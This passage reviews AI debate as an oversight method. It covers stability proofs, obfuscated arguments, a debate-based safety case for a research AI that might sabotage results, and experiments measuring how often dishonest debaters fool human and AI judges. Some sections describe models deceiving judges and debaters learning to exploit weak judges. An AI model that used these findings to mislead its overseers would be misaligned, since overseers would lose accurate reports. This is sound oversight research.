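An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. An argument that depends on all 100 of its steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% risk on each step can add up to certain failure. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion needs only a majority, ρ is 4. Each supporting study would need a 25% chance of being wrong before the majority could be certain to change.

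Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down:

- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness:** whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

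Together, these mean that the more often Alice lies, the lower her reward, as long as she has honest, stable arguments available. If she has none, the protocol rejects both true and false answers.

An earlier preprint stated the theorem with an incorrect definition of stability. It used the probability of each subclaim given the others, whereas the corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who then joined the paper found and fixed the mistake.

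The soundness guarantee also has practical limits. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using correct answers that nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice would have to divide long arguments into a few parts at a time. The guarantee also concerns average rewards, so it doesn't ensure that the judge can tell who is right in any particular debate.

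### Whether the original problem remains

Beth Barnes praised the technical work in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but didn't think it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. She had always considered them a problem of completeness, because a judge can get soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the protocol made that possible for her original examples. She also found the title "Avoiding Obfuscation" a bit misleading.

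Irving replied that he agreed. The post had already said that the work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The 2026 paper keeps the title but describes the protocol as mitigating the problem. Irving also wanted more experiments with people and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because later studies had been too weak to detect them.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments are hard to construct in practice, or that honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. Her own honest debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that a new protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where to look for a flaw. Such a protocol could accept a long, delicate proof while rejecting a claim about hidden factors.

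Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the answer. But a judge would need to know that the evidence was independent. Ten studies that use the same faulty instrument provide much less support than ten independent ones.

### Human judgment as a black box

These proofs treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when every party can consult such a box. Irving considers these proof schemes interesting for AI oversight only if they relativise.

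This requirement rules out relying on a well-known theorem, which shows that a single arguer can convince a fast judge of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, with no opponent. The proof turns the computation into equations, and a false claim then produces disagreement at almost every point, so a random check is very likely to catch it. But this requires a formula for every step, and nobody has a formula for whether a study is well designed. The theorem no longer holds with a typical oracle.

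One could try to make arguments stable with the same kind of equations, since the equations spread the evidence over many points. Irving objects that Alice must also know the answers to the new subclaims, and she generally wouldn't.

*How to Avoid Debate* recovers single-arguer proofs that relativise in two settings. In one, the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the other, the oracle follows a simple enough equation. The first setting's tolerance of errors resembles stability, so some questions that suit prover-estimator debate may not need an opponent.

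### A safety case that depends on stability

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company would use debate to train the system to be honest, and would keep training it while using it.

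Nobody can check most of the system's answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary process that considers every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide each line of debate. The safety case then requires that debate give nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process still give true answers when small errors affect it.

Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first claim because they can contain errors that the exhaustive process would find but the debaters miss. Buhl and colleagues expect a proof about prover-estimator debate to support this claim. Such a proof has to relativise because the process repeatedly consults human judgment. The second claim depends on stability, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of it blank.

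They argue that this gap threatens the protocol's usefulness more than its safety, because the protocol would give no answer to questions without stable arguments. That could exclude a lot of research. They acknowledge that a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may be hard to defend step by step. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so the prover could define the same term differently in separate subclaims without anyone noticing.

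### Whether a stronger judge escapes

A stronger trusted judge who can test all 100 groups in the billing argument will find the error, but may lose this advantage if the arguer can make its arguments longer. In the logic example, ten more rounds of splitting multiply the number of steps by 1,024, which roughly cancels out a thousandfold increase in the judge's speed. In a debate that follows only one branch, those rounds require only ten more exchanges from the arguer.

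Building the judge through amplification has the same problem. The person may divide a question into subquestions that the assistants can't answer. Barnes and Christiano say it isn't always possible to tell such a division from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions. They expect that arguments people can trust will have to be robust to errors, or small compared with the computation used in training.

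Extra resources help more on some questions than others. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reply considers questions that ask for the best option. A debater given more time will often find a better option, so if the answer changes depending on who gets the extra time, the judge has reason to doubt it. Extra time helps less with factoring, because a debater can search for a long time and have nothing to show until it finds a factor.

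A stronger judge can still avoid this problem if it can answer the original question another way. It can run the fast test on Alice's number and reject her claim without knowing which range contains a factor. In the billing case, it might reject the change because of patterns in earlier changes, but the programmer would have to trust its verdict, because it couldn't identify which of the 100 reasons was wrong.

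## Experiments, sorted by who knew what

Most debate experiments report how often the judge reached the right answer, which is not the same as how often anyone exposed a wrong argument. Suppose that a share a of the arguments a judge hears are for correct answers. The judge accepts a share t of those, and rejects a share r of the arguments for wrong answers. Then:

accuracy = a × t + (1 − a) × r

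Only r is relevant to exposure. When an AI system argued for the answer it preferred in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, that answer was correct on 88% of the questions about hidden texts. A judge that always agreed would be right 88% of the time, but r would be zero.

Even a high r can overstate exposure. A judge may reject a wrong answer because the evidence for the right one is good, even if nobody has shown where the wrong argument fails.

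The standard an experiment tests depends on who has the information. If both debaters have it and the judge doesn't, the debaters have equal access. If everyone sees the same material, the experiment tests whether a capable critic can make a flaw clear to a weaker judge. If only the arguer has the information, the opponent standard predicts that some lies will go unexposed. In all these designs, the only stand-in for the stronger trusted judge is the answer key that the experimenters use for scoring.

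### Both debaters have the text

In the earliest example, a 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues let two debaters choose which pixels to show an image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could not fake pixels, and they made no arguments in words.

Michael and colleagues used quotations from science-fiction stories instead of pixels. Their 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team, acted as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judges saw only 3.5% of the story in an average human debate, and lost points for every extra round they asked for. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions.

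| Who argued | Debates | Judge's accuracy | Consultancies | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 154 | 84% | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 76 | 80% |

Human debate's advantage over human consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, the team detected no difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and often repeated quotations.

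In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge missed it. A debate could have both problems. Better debaters could fix the first problem but not the second.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a positive result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used stories from the same collection. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Software checked every quotation against the story. The human results come from 21 judges, who made 953 judgments in the test phase. The team had selected these judges for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well.

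| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters led judges to the right answer more often, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. More persuasive consultants led judges to the right answer less often.

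It is less clear that the debaters were exposing each other's errors. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in Khan's results did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate didn't help either, which may mean that the debaters gained nothing from pointing out flaws in each other's answers. Much of the improvement could have come from the debaters searching the story for evidence and showing it to a judge who couldn't read the story.

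Khan and colleagues say their findings hold only where debaters can show verified evidence. Without it, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right.

Kenton and colleagues then tested three tasks with text hidden from the judge, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and 128 questions per task. Debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answers, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest model. Every judge did best when it could read the article, so debate is a poor substitute for giving the judge the information when someone can do that.

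### What an opponent changes

More recent work has used questions on which people hold strong views. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. They judged 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with reference sources it could cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among the sceptics, though the 4.7-point difference could have been chance.

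These averages can be split into the two quantities in the formula, t and r. In a debate between a right and a wrong answer, every mistaken verdict accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, so t and r are equal, but in consultancy they can be very different.

| Experiment | Wrong answer accepted, consultancy | Wrong answer accepted, debate | Right answer accepted, consultancy | Right answer accepted, debate |
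|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | 40% | 16% | about 88% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 30% | 84% | 70% |

The 88% figure is based on the assumption that the consultants argued for each side equally often. The consultancy figures for Rahman and colleagues combine sessions where the judge began with the right answer and sessions where the judge began with the wrong one.

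In both experiments, adding an opponent cut the success rate of wrong arguments by more than half. Right arguments also succeeded less often, especially in the second experiment. So an informed opponent seems to help people reject wrong arguments, but partly by making them more sceptical of all arguments.

Consultancy was most harmful to judges who were initially right. In 140 of Rahman's sessions, the consultant argued against the judge's correct initial answer. Only 49.3% of those judges still had the correct answer at the end.

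### A few fact-checks can make a judge worse

An informal experiment posted on an online forum tested what happens when the judge can check some of the hidden text. The author had an AI model write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, with 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times, with one copy arguing for the wrong answer. The judge could not read the descriptions, but it could ask another model whether the text supported a claim. That model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

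| Fact-checks allowed | Wrong side wins, 70B judge | Wrong side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but the author tried this on only 39 debates.

The author read the debates that the judges got right without checks and wrong with them. The larger judge usually went wrong because the checker gave a misleading answer. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the group had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the checker answered "no", which made the honest debater look wrong. The smaller judge more often checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, then trusted that debater more.

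In the debate about counting primes, the opponent chose which number the judge would check, whereas here the judge chose without knowing which claim mattered. The results don't show that letting the opponent choose would have helped, but it might prevent the kind of mistakes the smaller judge made.

The judges may have been able to guess many answers from their wording, so the low error rates without any checks call for some caution. The experiment had no condition in which the judge saw the two answers without a debate, and in the published example the correct answer is longer and contains more figures than the wrong one.

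### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, in which the person can't tell true answers from false ones. It serves that purpose well but is a weak baseline for debate.

The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a is 0.5 and the judge's accuracy is (t + r)/2. If the consultant becomes so persuasive that the judge always agrees, t is 1, r is 0, and accuracy is 50%. As consultants become more persuasive, accuracy must therefore eventually fall to chance, whatever the subject. A debater can't cause this, because an equally persuasive opponent argues for the other answer.

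Judges can also do worse with consultancy than with no help. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had AI judges assess solutions to mathematics problems. They scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

| Model that argued / judge | Solution only | Solution defended by its author | Debate |
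|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate scored higher than consultancy in every row, though for the smallest models the gain in accuracy could have been chance. Debate was clearly better than showing the judge the solution alone only in the first row. In the other two, the author's defence of its solution misled the judge, and adding a critic made up for part of the damage in one row and roughly all of it in the other. If debate had been compared only with consultancy, the gpt-oss result would have looked like an improvement, although the judge did about as well with the solution alone.

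A fairer test compares debate with the judge working alone and, when a text is hidden from the judge, with a judge who can read it. Kenton and colleagues made both comparisons. They write that beating consultancy is encouraging, but that strong evidence for debate would require it to do much better than the judge alone.

### The consequences of assigning a liar

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and told one debater to defend a wrong one. This guarantees there is something to expose and lets the researchers measure how often the wrong answer wins. But it makes the results harder to apply to a system that deceives for its own reasons.

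Developers train AI models to be honest, so the models may be bad at lying on request. In Michael's experiment, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued alone for the right one. Human consultants lied much more successfully. Khan and colleagues accept that their debaters tend to be honest, and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

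Carro and colleagues worked around the same tendency by requiring each debater to keep a consistent general position. Otherwise, models trained to be truthful might drift towards agreement and express the same view in different words.

An assigned wrong answer may also be easier to reject than one a model would choose. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when the consultant preferred the wrong answer than when it was assigned one. They suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong, which are where a real system's mistakes would come from, are harder than average.

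When the AI system argued alone for its preferred answer, judges were about as likely to be convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When the system faced an opponent, judges caught many more wrong answers and accepted somewhat fewer right ones. Rewarding a model for the judge's approval would therefore be less likely to reinforce its mistakes if the model had an opponent.

The judge also learns from the assignment that exactly one of the two answers is correct, and so can reject one by finding support for the other. In ordinary use, both answers could be wrong, or both debaters could favour the same wrong answer.

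Finally, the models in these experiments were instructed to win but were not trained on the verdicts they received. Training debaters to win might improve their rebuttals or their lies. Carro and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used training. In one, training models against copies of themselves improved the judge's accuracy. In the other, training against a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

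### Everyone sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues also used six tasks without hidden text, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on these too, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the five text-only tasks, the result depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
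- Gemma 7B did worse, probably because it was too weak to follow the arguments.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, also did worse.

The team read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, chose the wrong side. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the winning argument, but under the opponent standard these arguments still were not exposed.

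The other 12 debates came from a test of truthfulness. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. In one other, nobody could have settled the dispute without outside information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when a critic helps. A model solves one of 976 programming problems or 120 coloured-grid puzzles, and a critic using the same model decides whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

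Macro-F1 matters because correct and incorrect solutions were not equally common. A judge that accepted every puzzle solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts after a debate in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Judge did its own checking |
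|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings. In each, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen models fell from 14 to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt.

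In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. On code, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap, so the benefit there came from the criticism rather than the extra computing.

The same team's later work makes the judge's contribution look smaller. Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' recall, the share of cases of a given kind that they labelled correctly. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the fall. But the researchers suspect that the judge was often just adopting the critic's verdict, even though 98% of this pairing's correct verdicts included some checking. If so, the critic was acting more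 like a stronger trusted judge than an opponent who had to prove its case.

A commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. Nobody had to knowingly defend a wrong answer, so the experiment measures how well a critic catches honest mistakes. At the commenter's request, they also reported plain accuracy. After they added the mathematics problems, debate significantly beat consultancy in five of eight comparisons, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

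Judges did as well with the critic's opening statement alone as with the full debate, so rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from having three rounds instead of one. In the theory of debate, later replies are how a judge tells a sound objection from one that merely looks convincing, but these experiments provide no evidence that current judges benefit from them.

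### People and weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues studied both human and AI judges, dividing 507 people among five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. The debaters had no hidden text, but most participants would have been unable to check the facts themselves.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). They started below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started with more errors to correct, so comparing the two changes overstates debate's advantage. That group still finished about nine points above the consultancy group. However, the wrong side won 42% of the debates.

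Combining several people's verdicts helped a little more. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

The AI judges had no consistent benefit.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
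| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The judges that began above 80% already got most answers right, so a debate could do little to raise their accuracy but could lower it if the wrong side persuaded them.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. When the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, debate reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, while consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%, possibly because a debate always includes someone arguing for what the judge already believes, whereas a lone consultant sometimes argues only for the truth. Debate does not reduce accuracy for all such judges, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates.

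### The arguer knows and the opponent does not

A brief search of research papers from 2025 onwards found no experiment in which one AI debater had a decisive fact that its opponent lacked, though one may exist. None of the debates described above has this structure, so they don't test the opponent standard where it is weakest.

The term "information-asymmetric" can hide this gap. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses it for debates in which both debaters read the source text and the judge does not. Michael and Khan use it the same way.

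Courtroom experiments on how people decide when the facts aren't revealed, and Anthropic's auditing exercise, which varied how much investigators could see of a model, offer some indirect evidence, but neither involved AI systems debating each other. Consultancy may be a better guide because the judge can question the arguer and point out contradictions, as an opponent who has never read the story could. If such an opponent did no better than the judge's own questions, wrong arguments by skilled people would succeed about 40% of the time, as in Michael's consultancies, instead of the 16% in his debates.

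The experiment with fictional worlds could be adapted to test this. One debater would get the full description, and its opponent would get a copy without the paragraph that settles the question. The informed debater would argue for the answer that the paragraph rules out. Because the worlds are invented, the opponent couldn't know the missing fact from its training.

The researchers could then vary whether the judge is told that the opponent's copy is missing a paragraph, since a judge that isn't told has no reason to demand the paragraph. Repeating the debates with both debaters given the full description would show how many lies succeed because of the missing paragraph and how many succeed even against a fully informed opponent.
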